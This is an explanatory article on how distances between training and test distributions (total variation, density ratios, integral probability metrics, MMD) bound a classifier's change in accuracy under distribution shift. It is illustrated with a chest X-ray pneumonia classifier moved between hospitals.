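# Bounding a classifier's accuracy under distribution shift by the distance between training and test distributions

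## What is being bounded, and what counts as a bound?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on examples they held back from training. That accuracy is a guide to future performance only if future inputs resemble the held-back examples, and often they do not. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift. One response is to measure the distance between the two distributions and deduce from it how much the accuracy can have changed. The resulting inequalities belong to the theory of domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that deals with applying what a system learned in one setting to another.

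Suppose a classifier reads chest X-rays and answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". At hospital A, it is right on 95% of films. Hospital B, in another city, wants to use it, and the doctors there want to know what accuracy to expect.

A classifier can perform worse on data from a new source. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained pneumonia detectors on X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from others. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. A detector trained at Mount Sinai Hospital scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.717 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It scored 0.756 on X-rays from Indiana, which was not a statistically significant drop. They add that performance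 can also be better at a new site. Developers often miss these changes because they test on X-rays from the same source as the training X-rays, a practice that *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* criticises in work on COVID-19 X-rays.

### Accuracy as an average of zeros and ones

Write x for a film, y for its true label and h for the classifier, so that h(x) is the classifier's answer. The source distribution S is the distribution of labelled examples (x, y) at hospital A, where the developers trained and tested h. The target distribution T is the distribution of labelled examples at hospital B. The 0-1 loss, which Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, call the most natural way to count errors, is

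ℓ(h(x), y) = 1 if h(x) ≠ y, and 0 if h(x) = y.

The error of h under each distribution is the average of this function:

err_S(h) = E_S[ℓ(h(x), y)] and err_T(h) = E_T[ℓ(h(x), y)].

Accuracy is one minus error, written acc_S(h) and acc_T(h). If h misreads 50 films out of 1,000, the losses add up to 50 and their average is 0.05. (Strictly, err_S is the average over the whole distribution, and a sample only approximates it. With 1,000 films and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.)

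The classifier h is the same at hospitals A and B, so its loss on any given pair of film and label is also the same, and only the frequencies of the pairs change. The loss on any pair is at most 1, so a rare film cannot raise the average loss without limit, as it could with an unbounded squared error. Because of these two facts, a distance between S and T, such as the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event), limits the change in accuracy.

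### How the two hospitals can differ

A distribution over films x and labels y factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y). Each of the usual kinds of shift changes one factor and keeps the other factor in that product fixed.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify differences in age, sex, diet and genetics as covariate shift. Suppose hospital B has older patients than hospital A, but the films within each age group are alike at both. If h is right on 96% of films from patients under 65 and 91% of the rest, its accuracy is 95% at A, where four in five patients are under 65, and 93.5% at B, where half are.

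New scanners are harder to classify. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists them as a common cause of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues treat them as a separate category because an image is an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, and that seems the safer choice. If B's scanner blurs images, the same pixels may come from a different chest, and then the probability of pneumonia given the image has changed too.

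Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the distribution of films within each class stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends this assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of Mount Sinai films carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. If h detects 85% of pneumonia cases and clears 97.5% of healthy patients, its accuracy is 95% when 20% of films show pneumonia. Accuracy falls to 92.5% in a hospital where the share is 40% and rises to 97.25% where it is 2%, although the classifier has not changed. Label shift normally changes P(y | x) as well, since an ambiguous film is more likely to show pneumonia where pneumonia is common. It can coincide with covariate shift in special cases, for instance when the image fully determines the label.

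The last kind is a change in the labelling rule, where people at B would label the same film differently. Castro and colleagues give differing annotation policies and grading scales as examples. The Mount Sinai labels are a real example, because the software that produced them counted a film as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a simplified version in which the inputs stay the same and random noise corrupts the labels. If one label in ten flips at random at hospital B, a classifier with 95% accuracy drops to 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The images at A and B have the same distribution, so comparing them cannot reveal the drop. Every bound computed from unlabelled films therefore needs some assumption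 about labels.

Terminology varies. A change in the labelling rule is often called "concept shift", and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories, adding "conditional shift" to those above. Real hospitals can differ in several of these ways at once. Mount Sinai and the NIH differed in prevalence, labelling and the average age of their patients, which was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH.

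### What hospital B can measure

The standard setting has a labelled sample from the source and an unlabelled sample from the target (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023, *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*). Hospital B, for example, has an archive of films but no confirmed diagnoses. Its staff can compare B's films with A's and count how often h predicts "pneumonia", but they cannot measure h's accuracy on B's films.

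More unlabelled films do not make up for the information lost with the missing labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches this conclusion for the related problem of outputting a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability for each class. When inputs and labels may shift together without restriction, unlabelled inputs show how the inputs have changed but are not enough to certify the thresholds that such sets require.

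If B can afford to have experts label 400 randomly chosen films, the staff can measure the accuracy directly, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points if it is near 90%. Bounds based on distances are for cases where labeling is too slow or too expensive, or where someone must decide before the labels exist.

### A bound and an estimate

"Expect about 91% accuracy at hospital B" is an estimate. A good estimate is close on average over many hospitals but may be badly wrong about hospital B. "Accuracy at hospital B is at least 87%, provided that the probability of pneumonia given the film is the same as at hospital A and the distance between the two hospitals' distributions is at most 0.08" has the form of a bound. A bound holds for every pair of hospitals that meets its conditions, including the worst case.

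Many methods estimate accuracy on the target without target labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled source films of kinds that are more common at the target. Other methods start from the classifier's own confidence scores. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reviews these methods and observes that research on them has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the shift comes from, commonly that P(y | x) has not changed.

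*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) shows how much the distinction between an estimate and a bound matters in practice. It compared four estimation methods with a bound of its own on 11 image benchmarks with many kinds of shift. On networks trained in the ordinary way or with two of the four adaptation methods tried, the estimates missed the true accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points on average, and the true error stayed within the predicted error in only 12% to 30% of cases. An estimator that erred equally often in each direction would achieve this in about half of cases, so these methods tend to overstate accuracy, and when they did, it was by 8 to 12 points on average. The bound held in 99% to 100% of cases, depending on the version, but the average gap between prediction and truth was wider, at 15 points for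 the tighter version and 28 for the looser. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) repeated the comparison on a similar collection of datasets while testing a refinement of the bound. The estimates covered the true error in 10% to 29% of cases, and the original and refined bounds did so in 93% to 100%.

Rosenfeld and Garg include the word "almost" in their title because their bound depends on an assumption that can fail. Their method trains a second classifier, a critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. They then assume that the rise in disagreement from source to target is at least as large as the true rise in error. Some training methods undermine this assumption by making source and target data look alike to the network, and on such networks the coverage of the tighter version of the bound fell to 75%. Rosenfeld and Garg state that nobody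 can bound error under distribution shift without assuming something. A bound is therefore only as trustworthy as its assumptions, and its advantage over an estimate is that those assumptions are written down.

Bounds computed from finite samples usually hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is a small number such as 0.01. This probability is over the random draw of the samples, so a δ of 0.01 does not mean that the bound fails for 1% of hospitals.

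### Two directions

Suppose that d is a distance for which the change in accuracy can be no larger than d. Then two inequalities hold at once:

acc_T(h) ≥ acc_S(h) − d

acc_T(h) ≤ acc_S(h) + d

The first inequality gives a lower bound on target accuracy, and the second gives an upper bound. With a source accuracy of 0.95 and d = 0.08, accuracy at hospital B is at least 0.87. The upper bound is 1.03, which is uninformative because accuracy cannot exceed 1. It can be useful for a weaker classifier, though. With a source accuracy of 0.70 and the same d, accuracy at B lies between 0.62 and 0.78, so a hospital that requires 0.85 can reject the classifier without labelling any films.

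Researchers mostly state the first direction as an upper bound on error, which is equivalent to a lower bound on accuracy: err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + d. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, say that results in the field usually bound target error by source error plus a measure of shift. Many versions add a term for the labels. In the standard form given by Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, this term is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in a chosen class achieves. Estimating it generally requires target labels.

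Lower bounds on error are rarer than upper bounds, which is understandable because people who deploy a classifier mainly fear that it will do worse than promised. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) proves a lower bound under label shift for the larger of the classifier's errors on the training and test distributions. The bound grows in proportion to the change in class frequencies. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) relates a minimum error to the shift in the labels that a radar detector predicts.

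### Vacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous when it is true but excludes no possible value, as with "error is at most 1.3" or "accuracy is at least −0.3". For the classifier with 95% accuracy at hospital A, the lower bound on accuracy becomes vacuous once d reaches 0.95. The upper bound becomes vacuous once d reaches 0.05, so for a good classifier it nearly always becomes vacuous first.

A bound on error stops being informative well before it reaches the formal limit of 1. With two equally common classes, random guessing is right half the time, so an error bound above 0.5 doesn't guarantee that h does better than guessing. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore mark two zones in their plots, one above 1 for vacuous bounds and one from 0.5 to 1 for the range of a random classifier. When the classes are unequal, the bound must be tighter still. At the NIH's 1.2% prevalence of pneumonia, a program that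 labels every film healthy is 98.8% accurate, so a guarantee of 95% accuracy would be no evidence that a classifier can detect pneumonia.

Vacuous bounds arise easily with real images. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system from an X-ray alone, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. The probability that this network labels an X-ray as NIH is therefore close to 1 under the NIH distribution and close to 0 under the Mount Sinai distribution, so the total variation distance between them is above 0.99. For a classifier with 95% accuracy at Mount Sinai, the lower bound on accuracy at the NIH would be below zero. Yet the AUC of the Mount Sinai detector fell only from 0.802 to 0.717 on the NIH X-rays, so a vacuous bound does not show that a classifier has failed.

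## Why does a distance between distributions limit the change in accuracy?

The inequality err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + d holds only for a distance d that the change in error can never exceed. Total variation distance qualifies almost by definition. Let M be the set of labelled films that h gets wrong, that is, all pairs (x, y) with h(x) ≠ y. The error at hospital A is the probability of M under S, and the error at hospital B is the probability of M under T. Written as a formula, with G ranging over all events, total variation distance is

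TV(S, T) = max_G |S(G) − T(G)|.

M is one of these events, so its probability cannot change by more than TV(S, T). If h has an error of 0.05 at hospital A and the distance is 0.10, its error at hospital B is at most 0.15.

### Functions with values between 0 and 1

The same limit applies to the average of any function f with values in [0, 1]. This is useful because we often want to average something smoother than the loss, such as the probability that h is wrong about a patient of a given age. The proof has five steps and uses s and t for the densities of S and T (for a finite list of cases, these are the probabilities).

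1. The difference between the averages is E_T[f] − E_S[f] = ∫ f (t − s).
2. Divide the labelled films into U, where t is larger than s, and D, where it is not.
3. On D, f is at least 0 and t − s is at most 0, so D adds nothing positive to the integral. On U, f is at most 1, so U adds at most ∫_U (t − s), which is T(U) − S(U).
4. T(U) − S(U) is the change in the probability of one event, so it is at most TV(S, T).
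5. Exchanging S and T gives the same limit in the other direction.

Hence |E_T[f] − E_S[f]| ≤ TV(S, T).

U is also an event on which the two distributions differ most, because adding parts of D to U or removing parts of U cannot increase the difference. Both densities integrate to 1, so the probability gained on U in going from S to T equals the probability lost on D. Total variation distance is therefore the amount of probability that must move to turn S into T, and it equals half the integral of |t − s|. Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, give both forms.

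The smaller a function's range, the less its average can change between two distributions. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) proves that if f stays between α and β, its averages under S and T differ by at most (β − α) × TV(S, T). The proof subtracts the midpoint of the range from f. This doesn't affect the difference between the averages, because t − s integrates to zero, and it leaves a function whose absolute value is at most (β − α)/2.

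In the earlier example of two hospitals that differ only in age, the error is 4% for younger patients and 9% for older ones. The share of younger patients falls by 30 percentage points, so the distance between the age distributions is 0.30 and the plain inequality allows accuracy to fall by up to 30 percentage points. The sharper inequality allows a fall of at most (0.09 − 0.04) × 0.30 = 0.015, which is exactly the fall from 95% to 93.5%. But it requires measuring the error in each age group at A and assuming that it is the same at B.

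Many papers define the distance as twice the quantity used here. One is *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009), whose first theorem adds the doubled distance to the source error, along with a term for differences in labelling. In the example above, that would give 0.25 instead of 0.15 even with identical labelling. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) explains that half the doubled distance is enough because an error is never negative. In its example, the doubled distance is about 1.24, so the bound is vacuous. With half of that, 0.62, the bound is informative whenever the source error is below 0.38.

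### When the whole distance turns into error

The error rises by the full distance only if all the probability that T adds falls on films that h gets wrong and all the probability that T removes comes from films that h gets right. In the example with a source error of 0.05 and a distance of 0.10, the films that h gets wrong would have to become three times as common.

The definition of the distance does not rule this out, so someone who knows only the source error and the distance cannot improve on the bound. But the assumption is pessimistic for real classifiers. Siry and colleagues point out that the bound allows the set of mistakes to be any measurable set, whereas the mistakes of a particular kind of classifier may be far from arbitrary.

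The density ratio shows what actually happens. Let w(x, y) = t(x, y) / s(x, y), the number of times more common a labelled film is at B than at A. To turn an average over A's films into an average over B's, one multiplies each film's loss by w. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, use this identity to correct test results for self-driving cars when the mix of traffic situations has changed. Subtracting the source error gives the change in error exactly:

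err_T(h) − err_S(h) = ∫_M (w − 1) dS.

The integral covers only the films that h misclassifies, and it can be positive or negative. Misclassified films that have become more common (w above 1) raise the error, and those that have become rarer lower it. Over all films, w − 1 integrates to zero. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* uses this fact after dividing the inputs into those with a ratio above 1 and those with a ratio below 1.

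Suppose h reads every standard and bedside film correctly and misreads every film that shows a chest tube. The table gives the mix of films at hospital A and at three possible versions of hospital B, each at a distance of 0.10 from A.

| | Hospital A | More tubes | No tubes | More bedside films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard films (h is right) | 80% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Bedside films (h is right) | 15% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
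| Chest-tube films (h is wrong) | 5% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Density ratio w on the mistakes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in error | – | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% | 100% | 95% |

The first of these shifts changes accuracy by as much as the bound allows. The second is just as large and makes the classifier perfect, but this lowers the error by only 0.05, not 0.10, because the error was only 0.05 to begin with. The third leaves accuracy unchanged. Total variation distance measures how much probability moved but not where it went.

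Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about monitoring deployed models in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*. Speckles on a camera lens change the images, but they may harm a model's performance only through particular areas of the image. A detector that compares inputs registers the change whether or not performance suffers.

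The density ratio also leads to a better bound. For any number c ≥ 0,

err_T(h) ≤ c × err_S(h) + ∫ max(t − c s, 0).

This holds because t is never more than c s plus the excess of t over c s. With c = 1, the integral is the total variation distance and the bound is the same as the old one, but other values of c can give a much tighter bound. If no kind of film is more than 1.5 times as common at B as at A, then c = 1.5 makes the integral zero and the error at B is at most 0.075. The total variation distance could still be as large as one third, and the old bound would then allow an error of 0.38.

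Siry and colleagues derive this bound and choose the best c. They interpret the first term as the errors on films that both hospitals have, amplified because the proportions differ. The second term covers probability at B that has no counterpart at A, where they assume that h is always wrong. That assumption is harsh, but hospital A's records contain no evidence against it. Where there is no overlap, w is infinite and the signed formula can't be used. They concede that their bound is as hard to estimate from samples as the original.

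### The distance must include the labels

The loss depends on both the film and its label, so S and T in every formula above are joint distributions of (x, y). A distance between the distributions of films alone can be too small to bound the change in error. In the earlier example where one label in ten flips at random, that distance is zero, but the error rises from 0.05 to 0.14.

The joint distance measures this change. If each film at A has one definite label, the flips move one tenth of the probability to film-label pairs that never occurred at A, so the joint distance is 0.10 and the bound on the error is 0.15. The actual error is 0.14 because a few of the flips turn wrong answers into right ones.

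Under covariate shift, the distance between the input distributions is enough to bound the change in accuracy, because it equals the distance between the joint distributions. If s(x) and t(x) are the training and test input densities, the joint densities are s(x) p(y | x) and t(x) p(y | x), with the same p in both. Their difference is (t(x) − s(x)) p(y | x). Since p sums to 1 over the labels, summing the absolute difference over labels and integrating over inputs gives ∫ |t(x) − s(x)| dx. Half of this integral is both the joint distance and the input distance.

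The same calculation works for label shift, with class frequencies in place of the inputs. If the share of pneumonia rises from 20% to 40% and the films within each class stay the same, the joint distance is 0.20. The distance between the film distributions alone is at most 0.20. It is smaller if healthy and diseased chests can look alike, and a hospital that compares only its films would then underestimate the shift.

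### Choosing a smaller set of functions

Total variation distance considers every function with values in [0, 1], and for bounding the error of one classifier that is far more than necessary. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study the general scheme. Choose a class F of functions and take the largest difference between their averages:

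d_F(S, T) = sup over f in F of |E_S[f] − E_T[f]|.

The "sup" is the maximum difference, or the value that the differences approach if no function attains it. Any distance of this form is called an integral probability metric. If F consists of all functions with values in [0, 1], the distance is total variation. If F consists of all functions whose slope is at most 1 in absolute value, it is the Wasserstein distance. Limiting the functions' norm in a kernel's function space instead gives the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

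If F contains the loss of h, the bound is immediate, since the change in error is one of the differences that the maximum runs over:

|err_T(h) − err_S(h)| ≤ d_F(S, T).

A smaller class F never gives a larger distance, so a small F is preferable. If F contains only the loss of h, d_F is exactly the change in error, but computing it requires the labels that hospital B lacks. If F contains only constant functions, the distance between any two hospitals is zero, but this does not bound the change in accuracy because the loss is not constant. If the loss is outside F but dividing it by some number c puts it in F, the bound holds with c × d_F on the right. If no such c exists, a small d_F does not limit the change in error.

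A choice of F between these extremes can give a better bound. Suppose the films from A and B differ only in a small marker that technicians place in one corner. A program can use the marker to tell the hospitals apart perfectly, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous. But if the developers crop the corner before passing the film to h, the loss cannot depend on the marker. We can then take F to be the functions that ignore the corner. The distance for this F is zero, which proves that h has the same accuracy at both hospitals.

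*Domain Adaptation* (2009), an early work on the subject, starts from the bound based on the integral of |t − s|. It then moves to distances better suited to the learning task, such as one that compares probabilities over a restricted family of regions. Ben-David and colleagues restrict the regions for the same reason, since the only ones that matter are those where a classifier of the chosen type can make mistakes.

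Their second reason is that nobody can estimate total variation distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. One estimate treats the two samples as if they were the distributions. With detailed images, no film from A is identical to any film from B, so the event "this is one of the films in B's sample" has probability 1 in B's sample and 0 in A's. The estimate is therefore 1 even if the two hospitals have the same distribution. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that this estimate does not in general converge to the true distance, whereas the corresponding estimates of the Wasserstein distance (for bounded inputs) and the MMD (for bounded kernels) do.

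### Asking a classifier which hospital a film comes from

Another way to get at total variation distance is to train a second classifier, g, to tell the hospitals apart. Mix equal numbers of films from A and B, hide where each came from, and let g guess. If G is the set of films that g attributes to A, then

accuracy of g = ½ S(G) + ½ T(not G) = ½ [1 + S(G) − T(G)].

The best choice of G makes S(G) − T(G) equal to the total variation distance, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. Lu and colleagues prove the result in this form, and Tao, Xu and colleagues state it as a minimum error of ½ − TV/2 in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024). At a distance of 0 the best g can only guess, and at 0.10 it is right 55% of the time. A shift of 0.10 can therefore raise an error of 0.05 to 0.15 even though the best g, given a single film, does only slightly better than guessing.

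A trained g is rarely the best possible one. Its set G is just one event among all those in the definition of the distance, so

2 × (accuracy of g) − 1 ≤ TV(S, T).

Tao and colleagues show that the shortfall is exactly twice the amount by which the error of g exceeds the minimum. This shortfall makes the limit on the error of h too low. Suppose that the true distance is 0.10 but g reaches an accuracy of only 52%. The estimated distance is then 0.04, and adding it to the source error of 0.05 gives a limit of 9% on the error of h at hospital B, when the true limit is 15%.

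More test data would give a more precise estimate of g's accuracy, but would not show how much better another classifier could have done. Lu and colleagues give a formula for a conservative lower limit on the distance, but there is no matching upper limit. For example, if g is right on 55% of 4,000 held-out examples, split equally between source and target, one can be 95% confident that the distance is at least 0.06.

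The choice of g matters in practice. Lu and colleagues compared scenarios that self-driving cars met in the same region in different weeks. Six types of classifier reached an average accuracy of 54.9%, which corresponds to a distance of 0.098. When they varied the amount of training data instead, the average was 52.6%, or a distance of 0.052. They compared learned summaries of the scenarios, and summarising can only reduce the distance further. Redko and colleagues illustrate the effect of g with two intermingled samples that a linear classifier fails to separate and a nonlinear one separates fairly well.

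This dependence on g is less of a defect if the aim is to measure a smaller distance. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that every integral probability metric corresponds to the best performance of a source-versus-target classifier restricted to functions in F. The best linear classifier therefore measures the distance defined by linear classifiers, and that distance gives a valid bound if a linear classifier could separate the inputs h gets wrong from those it gets right. But Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes. In practice, one trains an approximation to that classifier, so the estimated distance is again too low.

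With suitable assumptions about the distributions, the estimate's average shortfall goes to zero as the samples grow. Tao and colleagues prove this for a Gaussian source and target, where the ideal boundary is a quadratic curve or surface that a classifier built on squares and products of the inputs can learn. For two one-dimensional Gaussians of unit variance centred at μ and −μ, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as μ^(−1/3) × (log n / n)^(2/3), up to a constant factor, where n is the size of each sample. This guarantee is stronger when the distributions are further apart, but the bound on accuracy is useful only when they are close.

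## How does a difference in mean embeddings bound the change in accuracy?

Total variation distance allows for every possible set of mistakes, whereas the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) allows only for functions that vary smoothly with the input. Computing the MMD requires only a measure of how similar any two films are, not a second classifier. But a bound based on the MMD needs an extra factor, which measures how abruptly the classifier switches between right and wrong as the film changes. Several published versions of the bound assume this factor is 1, and they can be false when that assumption fails.

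We assume covariate shift, so we only need to compare the distributions of films. Let r(x) be the probability that h is wrong about film x. Then err_S(h) = E_S[r] and err_T(h) = E_T[r], with the same r in both, so we need to bound how much the average of r can differ between S and T.

### Comparing average features

Suppose we describe each film by two numbers, its brightness and its contrast. Brightness averages 0.50 at A and 0.53 at B, and contrast averages 0.30 at A and 0.34 at B. The distance between the two average vectors is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

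If r is a linear function, r(x) = w·x + c, the constant c cancels and the change in error is w·(m_T − m_S), where m_S and m_T are the average vectors. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most the length of w times the length of m_T − m_S. Here m_T − m_S = (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05. If w = (0.2, 0.1), its length is about 0.224, so the error changes by at most about 0.0112. The actual change is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.010.

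This is the simplest form of the MMD bound, and it has two weaknesses. Real error rates are not linear in brightness, and two distributions can differ even when their averages are equal. If half of A's films have brightness 0.4 and half 0.6, while all of B's have 0.5, the average brightness is the same. Adding the square of the brightness as another feature reveals the difference, because its average is 0.26 at A and 0.25 at B. Each added feature makes more kinds of shift detectable and also allows r to take more shapes. A kernel makes it possible to use infinitely many features without writing them out.

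### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel k(x, x′) is a similarity score for two inputs that equals the dot product of their feature vectors, φ(x)·φ(x′). The linear kernel x·x′ uses the inputs themselves as features. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2σ²)).

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs one bandwidth σ apart and 0.01 for inputs three bandwidths apart. When x is a single number, its features are exp(−x²/(2σ²)) (x/σ)ⁿ / √n! for n = 0, 1, 2, …

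Each kernel has its own function space, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains the weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ a_i k(x_i, x), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is ‖f‖² = Σ a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j), taken over all pairs i, j. The space takes its name from the reproducing property, by which the value of f at x is the inner product of f with the feature vector of x:

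f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩.

The norm measures roughness because it limits how fast f can change. By Cauchy-Schwarz, f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most ‖f‖ times the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′). For the Gaussian kernel, that distance is at most |x − x′|/σ, so a function with norm B has no slope steeper than B/σ.

The mean embedding of a distribution is its average feature vector, μ_S = E_S[φ(x)]. Averaging both sides of the reproducing property gives ⟨f, μ_S⟩ = E_S[f], an identity that *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes as a reproducing property for distributions. The bound then takes two steps:

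1. E_T[f] − E_S[f] = ⟨f, μ_T⟩ − ⟨f, μ_S⟩ = ⟨f, μ_T − μ_S⟩.
2. By Cauchy-Schwarz, this is at most ‖f‖ × ‖μ_T − μ_S‖ in absolute value.

The length ‖μ_T − μ_S‖ is the MMD. Step 2 holds with equality when f points in the same direction as μ_T − μ_S, so the MMD is also the largest difference in averages over all functions with a norm of at most 1. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) starts from that second description and derives the first. If r equals a constant plus a function of norm B in the space, then

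|err_T(h) − err_S(h)| ≤ B × MMD(S, T).

Multiplying out the squared length of μ_T − μ_S turns every inner product into a kernel value:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2 E[k(x, z)] + E[k(z, z′)],

where x and x′ are independent films from A, and z and z′ are independent films from B. The MMD is therefore large when films resemble others from their own hospital more than they resemble films from the other one. To estimate it, one averages the kernel over pairs in the two samples. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, note that for kernels that depend only on x − x′ this estimate improves with sample size at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance converge more slowly as dimensions are added.

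The bound is exact for the two hospitals that differ only in age. Let x be the age group, and let k be 1 for patients in the same group and 0 otherwise. The share of each group changes by 0.30, so the MMD is √(0.30² + 0.30²) = 0.424. The error rates are 0.04 and 0.09. Subtracting the constant 0.065 leaves a function with values −0.025 and +0.025 and norm 0.0354. The bound is therefore 0.0354 × 0.424 = 0.015, which equals the fall in accuracy. Without subtracting the constant, the norm would be 0.098 and the bound 0.042.

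Neither factor can be interpreted on its own. Multiplying the kernel by 4 doubles the MMD and halves the norm of every function, so whether the loss has norm 1 depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### The loss jumps

With images, the norm of r is usually infinite because r has jumps or kinks where h's prediction changes. Let p(x) be the probability of pneumonia given the film x. h is wrong with probability 1 − p(x) where it predicts pneumonia and p(x) where it predicts no pneumonia, so r jumps by |1 − 2p(x)| at the boundary. The jump disappears only if p(x) = 1/2 for every film on the boundary, and even then r usually has a kink there.

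Schölpple and Steinwart (2023) recall in *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* that every function in the RKHS of a bounded, continuous kernel is continuous. If r has a jump, it is therefore outside the space, and no finite B exists. The Gaussian kernel's RKHS also excludes functions with kinks, because all the functions in it are infinitely differentiable.

A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong if one ignores this. Let S be the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let T be the same curve moved to mean 0.5. The classifier is wrong exactly when x exceeds 0.25. Its error is 0.401 under S and 0.599 under T, a rise of 0.197. (This equals the total variation distance, because T has the higher density precisely where x exceeds 0.25.) For these two distributions and a Gaussian kernel,

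MMD² = (2σ / √(σ² + 2)) × (1 − exp(−0.25 / (2(σ² + 2)))).

Bandwidth 1 gives an MMD of 0.217, and bandwidth 5 gives 0.094. If we assumed that the loss has norm 1, we would conclude from bandwidth 5 that the error can change by at most 0.094, which is less than half of the true change of 0.197. With bandwidth 1, the same assumption gives a bound that holds, but only by luck, because the MMD exceeds 0.197 only for bandwidths between roughly 0.6 and 1.7.

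### Smoothing the loss

The remedy is to split r into a smooth part and a remainder. Write r = c + g + e, where c is a constant, g lies in the RKHS with norm B, and e is what is left over. The inequality for g and the triangle inequality for e give

|err_T(h) − err_S(h)| ≤ B × MMD(S, T) + E_S|e| + E_T|e|.

If |e| never exceeds a, the last two terms add up to at most 2a, and many papers state the bound as norm times MMD plus twice the approximation error. This worst-case form works poorly for a loss that jumps. A continuous function cannot be close to 0 just to the left of a boundary and close to 1 just to the right, so for a full jump a is at least 0.5. Then 2a is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous. The averages E_S|e| and E_T|e| can still be small, because |e| is large only near the boundary. The worst-case form does work if no films lie in a gap around the boundary, since g can then rise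 inside the gap.

In the example with two normal curves, a convenient c + g is a blurred step. To build it, we start with a function that is −½ for the 4 units to the left of 0.25, +½ for the 4 units to the right, and 0 everywhere else. Only about one input in 10,000 lies outside those 8 units. We then blur the function with a normal curve of standard deviation σ/√2 and add ½. This is the narrowest normal blur for which the norm is finite, and it gives B² = 2/(σ√(2π)). The last column of the table shows the resulting limit on the change in error. The true change is 0.197.

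| Bandwidth σ | MMD | Norm B | B × MMD | Approximation error, S plus T | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.40 | 0.038 | 0.918 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.89 | 0.194 | 0.384 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.190 | 1.26 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 2.82 | 0.261 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 8.93 | 0.261 | 0.004 | 0.27 |

With this choice of g, the bandwidth of 5 guarantees almost nothing about the change in accuracy, although it seemed to limit the change to 0.094. Narrow kernels give a much tighter bound. As σ shrinks, B grows like 1/√σ and the MMD shrinks like √σ, so their product approaches 0.26 while the approximation error goes to zero. But these figures use the exact MMD. In practice, the MMD is estimated from samples, and B also multiplies the sampling error.

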